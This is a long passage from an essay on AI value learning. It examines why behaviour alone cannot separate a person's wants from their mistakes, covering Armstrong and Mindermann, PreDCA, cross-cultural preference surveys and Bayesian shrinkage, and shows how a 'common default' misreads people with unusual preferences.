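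The best answer to this is that the split matters for counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if someone had published the nuclear launch codes. A law that just lists the actual events can't answer those questions, though anyone who only wants to predict events doesn't need the split, in physics or in psychology. Simplicity and accuracy alone may well not give us laws that can answer counterfactual questions. If they do, it is presumably because the world really runs on simple rules that stay the same when the starting conditions change. It would be much more surprising if a brain contained a separate reward function that worked like that. Physicists can also set up new starting conditions and see what happens, whereas a learner that knows the whole policy already has the result of every such experiment.

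*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories of gravity always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one we use. But the choice between two explanations of a patient matters even if their predictions are the same, because they can call for opposite treatment.

The dispute over length is about whether a short rule could derive a list of mistakes from behaviour. A reasonable pair implies how far the patient falls short of her own interests in each situation, and this varies a great deal. For the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same at every step. The reasonable pair therefore contains both the behaviour and the list of mistakes, so it is longer than the policy unless a short rule derives the list from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the failure to find such a rule indicative, but not a proof. The critic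 seems right that the conjecture is open, but neither the result about the minus sign nor the problem of the patient who refuses morphine depends on it.

### Where does the exception go?

Armstrong and Mindermann consider one person at a time and don't discuss atypical people, so the following example extends their argument and uses invented numbers. Suppose a learner describes 1,000 patients and saves bits by stating something once for the whole group.

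The code could use the same planner for every patient. People have similar brains and make similar mistakes, so the code describes human reasoning once and then lists what each patient wants. When our patient refuses relief, the code can record the difference only in her reward function. It lists her as wanting to stay alert, and an AI that uses it respects her refusal.

The code could instead share one reward function across patients. People have similar bodies and needs, so it would describe human wants once and then list how each patient goes wrong in pursuing them. A patient who refuses morphine could then differ from the others only in her planner. The code would describe her as wanting relief and repeatedly making the same mistake, and an AI that used it would try to give her morphine despite her refusal.

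Her entry has the same length in both codes and saves the same number of bits on each refusal, so it enters both after four net refusals, as before. Since the lengths and predictions match, whether she is respected or overruled depends entirely on what the programmer chose to share. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, describes the simplest way of learning from human behaviour as assuming that people share one goal and pursue it optimally. That assumption shares both parts, so she can appear only among the model's errors.

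A more flexible code would allow exceptions of both kinds and use whichever was shorter. But this tends to bring back the common default in another form. Suppose interviews show that 40 of the 1,000 patients refuse morphine because they fear addiction and 10 because they value alertness. Recording that a new patient belongs to the first group takes log₂(1,000/40) = 4.6 bits, while recording that she belongs to the second takes log₂(1,000/10) = 6.6 bits. The shorter description puts her in the first group, at odds of 4 to 1. Further refusals of morphine won't change those odds, because both groups refuse it. The learner no longer assumes that she wants what most people want, but it still treats her as typical by assuming that she is mistaken in the way most refusers are.

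A different offer could change the odds. Suppose a nurse offers a drug that sedates just as heavily but isn't addictive. A patient who fears addiction should accept it about 90% of the time, and a patient who prizes alertness should refuse it about 90% of the time. One refusal shifts the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of fear to 9 to 4 in favour of alertness. A second refusal makes them 81 to 4, or about a 95% probability that the patient prizes alertness. So a learner can often distinguish an unusual want from one particular mistake if someone has specified the mistake and it would lead to different choices.

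The theorem applies again if the learner can add new mistakes to its list. If the patient turns down both drugs, the learner can replace "she irrationally fears addiction" with "she irrationally fears sedation", which fits all her choices. One could reasonably call a steady, lifelong aversion to sedation a preference for staying awake, but that is a judgement about what counts as a mistake, and further refusals can't confirm it.

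Looking at how a person reaches her decisions might help tell an unusual want from a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and chooses to call rather than fold. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand, and call so that he can win big. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If we could read Alice's algorithm and saw that she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would have to know that the part of the algorithm labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

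Some biases may be hard to separate from tastes. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste. Suppose a shopper will pay $20 for a mug, plus ten cents for every unit of whatever number they have just heard. A learner can put the ten-cent rule in the planner, as an anchoring bias, or in the reward function, as if high numbers made mugs nicer in the way that hunger makes food nicer. The rule takes about as many bits in either place.

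### Assumptions that people share

People distinguish wants from mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these priors normative assumptions because the priors concern what counts as a want or a mistake. For example, "people are at least weakly rational" would rule out the patient who wants confusion and reliably avoids it.

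In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers label only a few examples, such as one case of anchoring that they call a bias. The learner generalises from these to a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then interpret psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia, which contain a huge amount of further information about preferences. Without the labels, all this text is just more behaviour, and a learner could predict every word that a psychologist writes without treating any of it as evidence about what people want.

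In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The learner's categories match ours on the labelled cases but differ elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as even a perfect learner would misclassify images if it were trained on wrong labels.

Armstrong adds that the result still holds if the learner knows every human's policy. This matters for the common default because an AI can learn from data on a whole population that 86% of people would choose more painkillers, but not whether they want relief or are all making the same mistake. We are confident that they want relief because of assumptions that don't come from the data.

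*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that these assumptions come from our evolved machinery for empathy, which interprets other people by modelling them as beings like ourselves. The machinery is similar in everyone, so two observers usually reach similar conclusions about a third person, and the third person usually agrees with both. It also predicts behaviour quite well, because our goals and our ways of understanding goals evolved together. We therefore feel as though we simply see what other people want. But to a mind without this machinery, our interpretation would be complicated, and "humans are fully rational" would be simpler and fit all the same behaviour.

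The commenter Veedrac objected that preferences are as real as temperature. You can map temperatures to numbers so that hotter things get lower numbers, and a simplicity prior won't determine which mapping to use, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac argued that R is likewise arbitrary only as a way to represent preferences, and that in an objective sense people like happiness more than agony. The author answered that an outside observer would not have to describe us as having any specific preferences, and that it's enough for us to have them by our own judgment.

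Whatever the answer, this kind of empathy works well in typical situations and for people who resemble the observer, but it can fail people with unusual wants. Agreement between observers doesn't guard against this, because they err in the same direction. Two nurses who would want morphine may both think that a patient who refuses it is afraid. The warning sign is that the patient disagrees with them about herself, so an AI that learned to copy the nurses' judgement would need to give her own account some independent weight.

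Programmers can also introduce the assumptions without anyone noticing. Armstrong remarks that they may supply the labels implicitly, by correcting what look like obvious mistakes in the algorithm. For example, an early version of a medical system might infer that a patient would rather be in pain than sedated. Many programmers would treat that as a bug, and fixing it would teach the system that no patient has this preference.

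### Charity, humanity and a saucer of mud

Long before anyone tried to program a computer to infer what people want, philosophers of mind and language asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Most concluded that the interpreter must begin with some assumption in the stranger's favour. Their proposals differ in how far they assume that the stranger has ordinary desires.

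Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should read a stranger as mostly right. Davidson applied it mainly to beliefs, but he also wanted an interpretation on which the person is "a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. So charity does assume ordinary desires, though only as a background against which particular disagreements can stand out. In the patient's case, charity about desires makes the unusual want less likely, but charity about beliefs makes it more likely, because it counts against her having a wildly false view of addiction. Davidson's principle doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

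Richard Grandy thought that charity sometimes leads us to credit people with truths they could not have known. He imagines a guest, Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden. Under strict charity, we would interpret Paul as saying something true about the man in the garden. Grandy's alternative, the principle of humanity, is to choose the interpretation on which Paul's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world as ours are, which here means that Paul has made an understandable mistake.

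The principle of humanity relies less on ordinary desires, because it looks for an ordinary connection between a person's past and what they want. Freud had spent his life thinking and writing, and most of us can see how that might lead someone to value a clear head above comfort. Under this principle, we would therefore accept his wish as a want. If the patient has instead watched a brother become addicted to painkillers, we would probably favour fear as the explanation. The principle works much less well when the interpreter knows nothing about the person's past, as was the case for the AI that had only an age and a diagnosis.

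David Lewis proposed that an interpreter should attribute reasonable desires rather than perverse ones, even when both fit the behaviour. In one of Lewis's examples, we should take someone to want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. This comes close to a simplicity prior, and the perverse desire has the form that worries us: a common default with an exception attached. But Freud's goal, with its conditions about aspirin and torture, has that form too. Freud's conditions are relevant to why anyone would care about a clear head, whereas being born on a Monday is irrelevant to why anyone would care about living, and two conditions can differ in this way even if they are equally long.

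Elizabeth Anscombe's example involves no complexity. Someone says they want a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that they just want it. Anscombe held that we don't understand this as a want until the person can say what is good about having the mud, in a way that lets us see the appeal. The answer can be eccentric, so her test doesn't require common desires, but it does require the person's idea of what is good to overlap with ours.

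A simplicity prior favours the want for a saucer of mud over Freud's goal, because "wants a saucer of mud" is only a few words long and Freud's goal takes a whole sentence. Anscombe's test reverses the order, because Freud could explain the point of staying lucid and the mud-lover can't explain the point of having the mud. For exceptions about pain and death, Anscombe's order seems much better. But her test disadvantages people who can't give reasons, and many of the patients in question are too ill to speak.

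Dennett's rule, quoted in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, relies the most openly on convention of the group. Under it, we work out what desires an agent *ought* to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Most people applying the rule would attribute a desire for relief to a patient in severe pain. Dennett's aim was prediction, and a predictor can revise its guess after the patient refuses relief a few times, but an AI trying to satisfy the desire may act on its first guess.

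### PreDCA and the user with a complicated goal

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), relies on simplicity to infer what a user wants but avoids the degenerate pairs. It is part of a plan for aligning very capable AI, and Kosoy has since renamed it. The AI first looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing. It then identifies the user among them, for example by choosing the agent in closest causal contact with the AI. Finally, it infers the user's utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function, and tries to maximise it.

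Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains the last step with a shopper called Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of fruit and vegetables. The function "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her choices perfectly but is long. "Pick red things" also fits and is short, so the AI prefers it. This is probably right about Alice, but if she can't stand radishes, the AI will learn this only from situations where she would leave them.

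The summary *PreDCA* gives the formula. Leaving out some notation, the probability that the user has utility function U is

$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi}\big[U(\pi) \ge U(\pi^*)\big]}$$

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U, π\* is the user's actual policy and π is a policy chosen at random. The denominator is the chance that a random policy would serve U at least as well as the user does. A utility function gets credit for being short and for being something that the user is unusually good at achieving.

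The degenerate explanation that sets U to zero everywhere gets no credit for fit, because every random policy does as well as the user and the denominator is 1. If U is the negative of what she really wants, it also gets no credit, because nearly every random policy does better than she does. A function that rewards her for doing exactly what she does gets enormous credit for fit, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) notes that such a contrived function will typically fail because its description is so long. PreDCA escapes Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by making a mild normative assumption, that people are better than chance at getting what they want.

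The formula is also kinder to simple exceptions than the model of 1,000 patients was. K(U) measures the length of one user's goal without reference to anyone else's, so "alertness before comfort" takes about as many bits as "comfort before alertness". A patient with an unusual but simple want pays nothing for being unusual. (She could still run into trouble at an earlier stage. Soto mentions using a rough model of a human to decide which agent is the user, and if that model included ordinary human wants, it might not recognise her.)

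PreDCA is more likely to make the opposite error and take a mistake for a want. If the patient consistently refuses morphine out of an exaggerated fear of addiction, the goal "avoid morphine" is short and fits her very well, because a random policy would hardly ever avoid morphine as successfully as she does. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats irrational behaviour as the result of limited computation, limited information or noise, and observes that people tend to behave differently once they learn of their irrationality. This suggests that the patient's refusal is a mistake if she would change her mind after hearing the true risk of addiction. PreDCA could in principle apply this test, because it takes into account the user's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

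A complicated goal is harder for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Freud faces 100 possible situations with two options each, and that a goal's score is the number of situations in which he does what the goal recommends. The simple candidate is "a clear head at all costs". The complicated one adds the aspirin and the point at which only torture is left, which takes 30 more bits. Suppose the complicated goal is what he actually wants and he follows it perfectly.

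Freud matches the complicated goal in all 100 situations. A random policy would do so with probability 2^(−100), so the complicated goal scores 100 bits for fit. If the two goals disagree in five situations, Freud matches the simple goal in the other 95. About 79 million of the 2^100 possible policies match it at least that well, so the simple goal scores 73.8 bits. The complicated goal scores 26.2 bits higher for fit, but its description is 30 bits longer, so the simple goal has the better overall score. With six disagreements, the difference in fit grows to 30.2 bits, and the complicated goal scores slightly better overall.

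Six situations out of 100 is a low threshold, and the situations count even if they never happen. But the threshold rises quickly if the user is fallible. If Freud acts against his own goal 10% of the time, the two goals have to disagree in about 17 situations for the complicated one to be favoured. Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to be stable only for strongly agentic users, and presumes that the inference becomes more or less perfect only in the limit where the user already acts optimally and needs no help. Short of that limit, Kosoy warns, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more capably. Even for an idealised case, a conjecture that the goal would be essentially unique turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may be true.

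The count also treats all situations alike. Freud's two possible goals call for different actions on only a few occasions, most of them at the very end of his life. An AI that settled on "a clear head at all costs" would have served him well for years, then withheld the sedation he asked for in his last two days.

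## How often, and for whom, is the common preference the wrong guess?

An AI that applied the common default to pain relief would be wrong about at least 7% of the people in the British survey and about 40% of those in the Swiss one. No single error rate covers all human preferences, since people agree much more about broad values than about particular choices. Even if the default is usually right about each preference, it will seldom be right about all of one person's preferences when there are fifty of them.

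### Broad values

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used surveys in which people rated dozens of values, such as honesty, social justice, wealth and pleasure, as guiding principles in their lives. They grouped the values into ten types and averaged the ratings for each nation. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, benevolence (being helpful, honest and loyal to people close to you) ranked first on average and power ranked last.

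Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's average ratings with those of the other nations, with 1 meaning an identical pattern. The median correlation was 0.92, and it was almost as high among schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. They also cite studies from many countries in which such ratings predicted behaviour, including voting and choice of occupation, which suggests that the ratings are not just lip service.

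The main exceptions were in Africa. Students from six African nations had a mean correlation of 0.73 with the worldwide pattern, and the black African samples of students and teachers all ranked conformity first. Some of these samples gave unreliable data, which Schwartz and Bardi think explains part of the difference. But the African student samples correlated at 0.94 with one another, so they seem to share a different order of values. A learner could describe that order once for the whole region, using few bits per person.

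All these correlations compare averages, and averaging hides most of the differences between individuals. If each person's ratings correlated only 0.4 with the worldwide pattern, and people departed from it independently of one another, the average ratings of 200 people would still correlate with it at about 0.99. (This calculation is not Schwartz and Bardi's.) An AI that correctly predicted every nation's average values could therefore still be wrong about a large share of the people in each nation.

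### How much a person's country reveals

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) reports on individuals' answers to the Global Preference Survey, which questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries on their patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and punish unfairness. Some questions offered fairly concrete choices, such as one between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months.

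Country averages differed by at least one standard deviation on every trait, but differences between countries accounted for only 7% of the variation among individuals in readiness to punish unfairness and 13.5% in patience, the highest figure. The rest was variation among people in the same country, though some of this is measurement error, because people don't answer the same question identically every time. On a very cautious assumption about the error, the true share for countries would be about three times as high. The paper states with confidence that the true share is below half.

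Knowing someone's country doesn't help much in guessing their preferences. If differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in preferences, knowing the country reduces the typical error of a guess by about 5%, because √0.9 ≈ 0.95. Even at 30%, it reduces the error by only 16%.

Other demographic facts don't add much. Country, sex, age and self-rated maths skill together accounted for 11% to 17% of the variation, depending on the trait. Women were almost a fifth of a standard deviation more risk-averse than men. If the trait has a bell-shaped distribution in both sexes, a randomly chosen woman is more cautious than a randomly chosen man only about 55% of the time. This is discouraging for proposals to use surveys matched by age and sex to predict the wishes of patients who can't communicate, although wishes about dying may depend on age and sex more than patience does.

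Two groups can give very similar answers even when their members often disagree. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared groups on 22 social variables. According to the University of Bath's *More unites us than divides us say researchers*, men mirrored 95% of women's responses on average, and people from one nation mirrored 80% of the responses from another. These figures measure the overlap between two groups' answers. If half of all women and half of all men prefer tea to coffee, the overlap is 100%, but a woman and a man picked at random will agree only half the time.

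### From a value to a choice

People who share a value can still disagree about what it requires. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) compares the behaviours that students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom associate with values such as equality and helpfulness. In a study of 630 students, it reports several meaningful differences between the countries and a lot of variation within each.

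Two daughters might both put benevolence first but disagree about whether kindness to their dying father means giving him more morphine or keeping him lucid for one more conversation. An AI usually has to act at this level of detail. It can safely guess that almost anyone values kindness, but it can't work out from that how much morphine a particular daughter would want her father to have.

### Nearly everyone is an exception somewhere

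Suppose that 90% of people share each of 20 preferences, and that having one of them doesn't make a person any more likely to have another. The proportion who share all 20 is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. With 50 preferences it is about 0.5%, so 199 people in 200 are exceptions in at least one respect. The average person has two unusual preferences out of 20, or five out of 50. If opinion is more divided, far fewer preferences are enough. With ten choices as divided as the Swiss one between relief and alertness, only about 0.5% of people would be in the majority on all of them.

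Someone who rejects one convention is more likely to reject others, so real preferences are not independent. Suppose 80% of people are conventional and have a 95% chance of holding each common preference, while the other 20% have a 70% chance. Overall, 90% of people share each preference, but more people share all of them than if the preferences were independent.

| How the exceptions fall | People who share all 20 | People who share all 50 |
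|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 0.5% |
| More often on the unconventional 20% | 29% | 6% |
| Always on the same 10% of people | 90% | 90% |
| As evenly as possible | 0% | 0% |

(In the last row, everyone has exactly two unusual preferences out of 20, or five out of 50.)

Correlation changes who bears the default's errors but not the total, which averages two per person in every version with 20 preferences. In the second row, the default makes one error about a typical conventional person and six about a typical unconventional one. A designer who looked only at the 90% accuracy would miss this difference.

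### The average pilot

US Air Force data show how rarely people are typical in every respect, though they concern bodies rather than preferences. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) selected ten measurements that matter for clothing design from a survey of 4,063 flying personnel. He counted a man as average on a measurement if the man's measurement was within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that typically covered 25% to 30% of the men.

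Daniels applied the measurements one after another. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest circumference. Sleeve length reduced the group to 143 men, and crotch height reduced it to 73. Two men were still average after nine measurements, but neither was average on the tenth.

Body measurements are correlated (tall men tend to have long arms, for example), so more men remained after each step than if the measurements had been independent. Daniels also lists how many of the 4,063 men were average on each measurement separately. Based on these counts, about six men would have remained after five steps if the measurements had been independent, but 28 did. After nine steps, the expected number would have been 0.05, and the actual number was about 40 times that. No one remained after the tenth step.

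The comparison exaggerates the problem for preferences, however. Daniels's definition of average excluded more than half of the 4,063 men on each measurement, whereas a preference that 90% of people share excludes only 10%. If 90% of the men had passed each of ten independent tests, 35% would have passed all ten.

A common default also differs from an average because it is always something that somebody wants. If half of all patients want to be fully alert and half want deep sedation, the average preference is for moderate sedation, which none of them wants. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* makes the general point that an average may describe few people when a distribution has two or three peaks.

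*A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with newer data and a slightly wider definition of average. Three of 6,068 US military personnel, all men, were average on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians were. About a third of the military sample were women, but none got past the sixth measurement, presumably because the averages pooled both sexes and so lay closer to the men's. Similarly, a default that a learner computes from a mixed population can fit the smaller group badly, even with plenty of data on that group.

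### Findings about people that are false of most people

An AI can also pick up common patterns from published research, where a sentence that begins "people judge" usually reports a difference between averages. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, reanalysed data behind ten publications on moral and social psychology. The proportion of participants whose answers matched the whole pattern in a published claim ranged from 3% to 50%. They looked for examples of this mismatch, so these figures don't show how common it is. But readers are likely to be misled when it does occur, because between 73% and 80% of the researchers they surveyed thought that such claims were meant to describe most of a study's participants.

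One of the ten publications was their own. On average, its participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, but the order reversed if the helper had to choose between the two. Only about 30% of participants individually showed this pattern, though it was still the most common, and the next most common fitted about 13%. McManus and colleagues accept that the published pattern is the best bet for a new person's answers. In this case the common default is the best single guess, but it is wrong for about 70% of people.

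Part of the shortfall arises because participants counted only if they matched every part of a pattern. If 70% of people match each of three independent parts, only 34% match all three.

Relationships between variables can be even harder to transfer from groups to individuals. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) borrows an example about typing. Across typists, higher speed goes with fewer mistakes, because experienced typists are both faster and more accurate. But any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster, so advising them to speed up based on the group pattern would make their typing less accurate.

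Fisher and colleagues tested how well group data describe individuals in six datasets where people repeatedly recorded their moods or symptoms, or had their heart rate monitored. Averages transferred well. For 14 of the 15 variables, the average across people and the average within people over time were within 7% of each other.

Correlations transferred much less well. The correlation between fear and avoidance of activities averaged 0.46 across people, but only 0.23 within one person over time. The within-person correlations also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.23 that hardly shrank when the researchers removed the influence of each observation on the next. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that the correlation was negative for a small portion of individuals, who seemed more inclined to approach things when afraid. Across the six datasets, correlations varied about two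 to four times as much between individuals as between snapshots of the group. Even in what Fisher and colleagues call the best case, only 68% of individuals' correlations fell in the range that the group data predicted for 99.7%.

Suppose a survey finds that the more anxious patients in a hospice want heavier sedation. A particular patient may still want less sedation on her anxious days than on her calm ones, so that she can talk to someone.

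Replying in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried object that Fisher and colleagues' requirement is too strict. Ergodicity is roughly the condition that everyone works in the same way and stays the same over time. Adolf and Fried argue that a group finding can apply to individuals without it if researchers control for how people differ or change. This seems right, and it means that an AI doesn't have to ignore what it knows about other people. But the AI has to know which differences matter, and *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* warns that researchers often don't. A hospital chart, for example, records a patient's age and diagnosis, but probably not that she has spent her life writing.

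### A card in a purse

Some people differ from the common default in well-documented ways, and the evidence that would reveal their preferences varies considerably from case to case.

In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at a hospital in Ontario after a car accident. By default, one would assume that a badly injured person wants a life-saving blood transfusion, and the doctor gave her one. But a nurse had found a card in her purse on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. Malette recovered and sued. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 for battery.

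Malette presumably wanted to live, as most people do, but obeying what she believed to be God's command mattered more to her. Her everyday behaviour would have given little hint of how she would rank the two, because most people never have to choose between them. One written sentence was far better evidence than years of observation. (The doctor doubted that the card still expressed her wishes, and an AI that found such a card might have the same doubt.)

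### Whose preference is it?

Most people would guess that the parents of a deaf child want the child to hear. Mitchell and Karchmer found in *Chasing the Mythical Ten Percent* (2004) that more than nine in ten deaf children in the United States have hearing parents, so the evidence for this guess comes mainly from hearing parents. Deaf parents may not share this preference, because many people who grow up signing regard the Deaf as a community with its own language and culture and do not think of deafness as a defect.

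Josh Aronson's documentary *Sound and Fury* (2000) follows two such parents, Peter and Nita Artinian, who decide against a cochlear implant for their young daughter Heather. One of their fears is that an implant would draw her away from the Deaf world. The language they used at home and the community where they wanted to raise their children were strong evidence of this preference, which a hearing test would not have revealed.

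Heather herself had asked for an implant, and she got one a few years later with her parents' support. An AI that stored a single preference for the whole family would have been wrong about at least one member. It would also have needed to notice when the parents changed their minds.

### When behaviour says little

*Asexuality* (Bogaert, 2004) analysed a survey of more than 18,000 people in Britain and found that about 1% reported never having felt sexually attracted to anyone. The default predicts that an adult without a sexual partner would like one, but an asexual person may want a romantic relationship without sex, close friendships, or a lot of solitude.

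Behaviour is weak evidence of whether someone is asexual. Someone who never has sex might be asexual, unable to find a partner or keeping a religious vow, and some asexual people have sex because a partner wants it. The obvious way to find out is to ask. An AI could also mistake a lack of desire for a malfunction rather than an unusual preference, an error psychiatrists have had to guard against too. Under the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, clinicians should not diagnose a disorder of sexual desire if a person's identity as asexual explains the lack of desire.

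Behaviour can be much more informative about ascetics. Tenzin Palmo, a Buddhist nun, spent twelve years in a cave in the Himalayas. According to Vicki Mackenzie's biography *Cave in the Snow* (1998), she slept sitting up in a wooden box. The common preference would be the wrong guess about her bed, food, heating and company. She stayed for years when she was free to leave, so it is very unlikely that she lived this way because she was destitute, as a visitor who saw her for one night might have guessed.

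Palmo also shows how correlations between preferences help a learner. She differs from the default in many ways, but a single line about giving up comfort for meditation predicts nearly all the differences. Someone with the same number of unrelated differences would need a much longer description.

All these people are easy cases in one way, because their preferences have names. A system trained on a lot of text will have encountered Jehovah's Witnesses, Deaf culture, asexuality and religious retreats, so it only has to work out that a particular person belongs to the group. No such label exists for the patient in Toronto who wanted to stay clear-headed but had come to accept some fogginess. People like her may be at greater risk from the common default than people whose differences are more striking.

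### The man who counts blades of grass

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls admits that we would look for other explanations first, for example that the man is trying to avoid other people. But if he really enjoys counting grass, and there is no feasible way to change this, Rawls concludes that a rational plan of life for him will centre on it.

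This want is extremely rare, but it takes only a few words to state. By contrast, a widower might want his garden to stay as his wife left it. She pruned the roses hard every February, except for the white one by the door, turned the bench to face the neighbour's pear tree, and let nettles grow behind the shed for the butterflies. Wanting to preserve something a dead wife loved is common, but a full description of what he wants might run to several pages.

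The grass counter and the widower are at risk from different penalties. The rarity penalty is the number of bits needed to record that a new person has the want, which is log₂(1/*f*) if a fraction *f* of people have it. It is 6.6 bits for a want that 1% of people have, and 33 bits for a want that only one person on earth has. The complexity penalty is the number of bits needed to state the want itself. If "count" and "grass" each come from a list of 1,000 words, the grass counter's want takes about 20 bits. The widower's want, which takes several pages to describe, would need thousands of bits.

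Which of them fares worse depends on how the learner assigns its prior. A system that takes its probabilities from a survey applies only the rarity penalty. If no respondent counted grass, it would give the grass counter's want zero probability, however simple that want is. PreDCA ignores how common a goal is and applies only the complexity penalty, so it would handle the grass counter well but might never learn the details of the garden. A code that lists exceptions to a common default applies both penalties, so it most penalises a want like Freud's, which is rare and has many conditions.

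The complexity penalty on a preference also depends on what the learner already knows. A widower might want his garden kept as it was in his wife's last summer, including the nettles. If the AI has photographs from that summer, "keep it like this" is a short description of what he wants. Without them, his preference takes longer to describe, while a short description such as "he likes a tidy garden" would fit most of what he does. An AI that relied on that description would cut down the nettles.

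Few people want anything as unusual as counting grass, but many probably care about details of a particular house, child or friendship that nobody else would think to write down. The complexity penalty can therefore cause errors even about people whom any survey would class as typical.

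## How much evidence about one person should outweigh the common pattern?

In the model of 1,000 patients, a patient who kept refusing relief became an exception after four net refusals. A threshold like that suits a want with only two possible values, but many wants are a matter of degree. One patient would accept some drowsiness in return for a lot of relief, another would accept almost none, and most are in between. For wants like these, an AI has to decide how far to move its estimate from the population average towards what one person's behaviour suggests.

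Statisticians often use a hierarchical Bayesian model to weigh evidence about one person against the common pattern. It assumes that each person has their own preference, that their choices are noisy evidence of it, and that preferences across people form a distribution with some average and spread. The model estimates the individual preferences and the distribution together. Each person's choices help establish what people in general want, which helps interpret the choices of someone who has made only a few.

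Suppose a number measures how strongly a patient favours alertness over relief. Across the population it has variance v. The AI observes one patient n times, and each observation has noise variance σ², so the average of her readings, x̄, has sampling variance s = σ²/n. If both preferences and noise follow bell curves, the best estimate of her preference is

$$(1-B)\,\bar{x} + B \times \text{population average}, \qquad B = \frac{s}{s+v}$$

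Shrinkage moves an estimate for one person towards the population average, more strongly when there is little data on that person. Liu and Zhang (2026) give the version for several tastes at once in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*.

The weight B is easier to interpret when written as (σ²/v)/(σ²/v + n). The population average counts for as much as σ²/v observations of the person. If v is 1 and the noise variance σ² is 4 (both invented values), the average counts for as much as four observations. It then gets 80% of the weight after one observation of the person, 50% after four, and 20% after sixteen.

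Minimising the total description length of a two-part code also produces shrinkage when a want is a matter of degree. If the code is based on the bell curve, describing someone three standard deviations from the average takes about 6.5 bits more than describing someone exactly average.

### Three standard deviations from the average

For a person at distance t from the population average, the expected squared error of the shrunk estimate is

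$$(1-B)^2 s + B^2 t^2$$

The term with s comes from the noise in her readings, which shrinkage reduces, and the term with t comes from pulling the estimate towards an average she doesn't share. After one observation, B is 0.8 and the total is 0.16 + 0.64t². Across the population t² averages 1, so the average error is 0.8, compared with 4 for an AI that relies only on the person's own reading. But for someone three standard deviations from the average, the error is 0.16 + 5.76 = 5.92, which is worse than the 4 she would get from an AI that knew nothing about other people.

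Shrinkage hurts a person when its error exceeds s, the error of the unshrunk estimate. That happens when B²t² is greater than sB(2 − B). Dividing by B² and substituting for B gives

$$t^2 > 2v + s$$

| Observations | Weight on population | Average error, unshrunk | Average error, shrunk | Shrunk error at three standard deviations | People whom shrinkage hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 5.92 | 1.4% |
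| 5 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 2.02 | 9% |
| 10 | 29% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 12% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 15% |

As evidence accumulates, shrinkage hurts more people but hurts each of them less. The person three standard deviations from the mean loses 1.92 after one observation, 0.54 after ten and about 0.01 after a hundred. Her relative loss peaks at about five observations, when shrinkage makes her error 2.5 times what it would be using her data alone. The ratio is lower after one observation because her own reading is so noisy that ignoring the population wouldn't help her much.

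Among all patients whose one reading is 3, the true preference averages 0.6, because most of them are fairly ordinary people with an unusual reading. The AI's reasoning is therefore sound when it estimates 0.6 for each of them, but that estimate is much too low for the rare patient whose true preference is 3, and one reading can't distinguish her from the rest. A smaller B would improve the estimate for her but worsen it for most other patients.

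### Clemente and Munson

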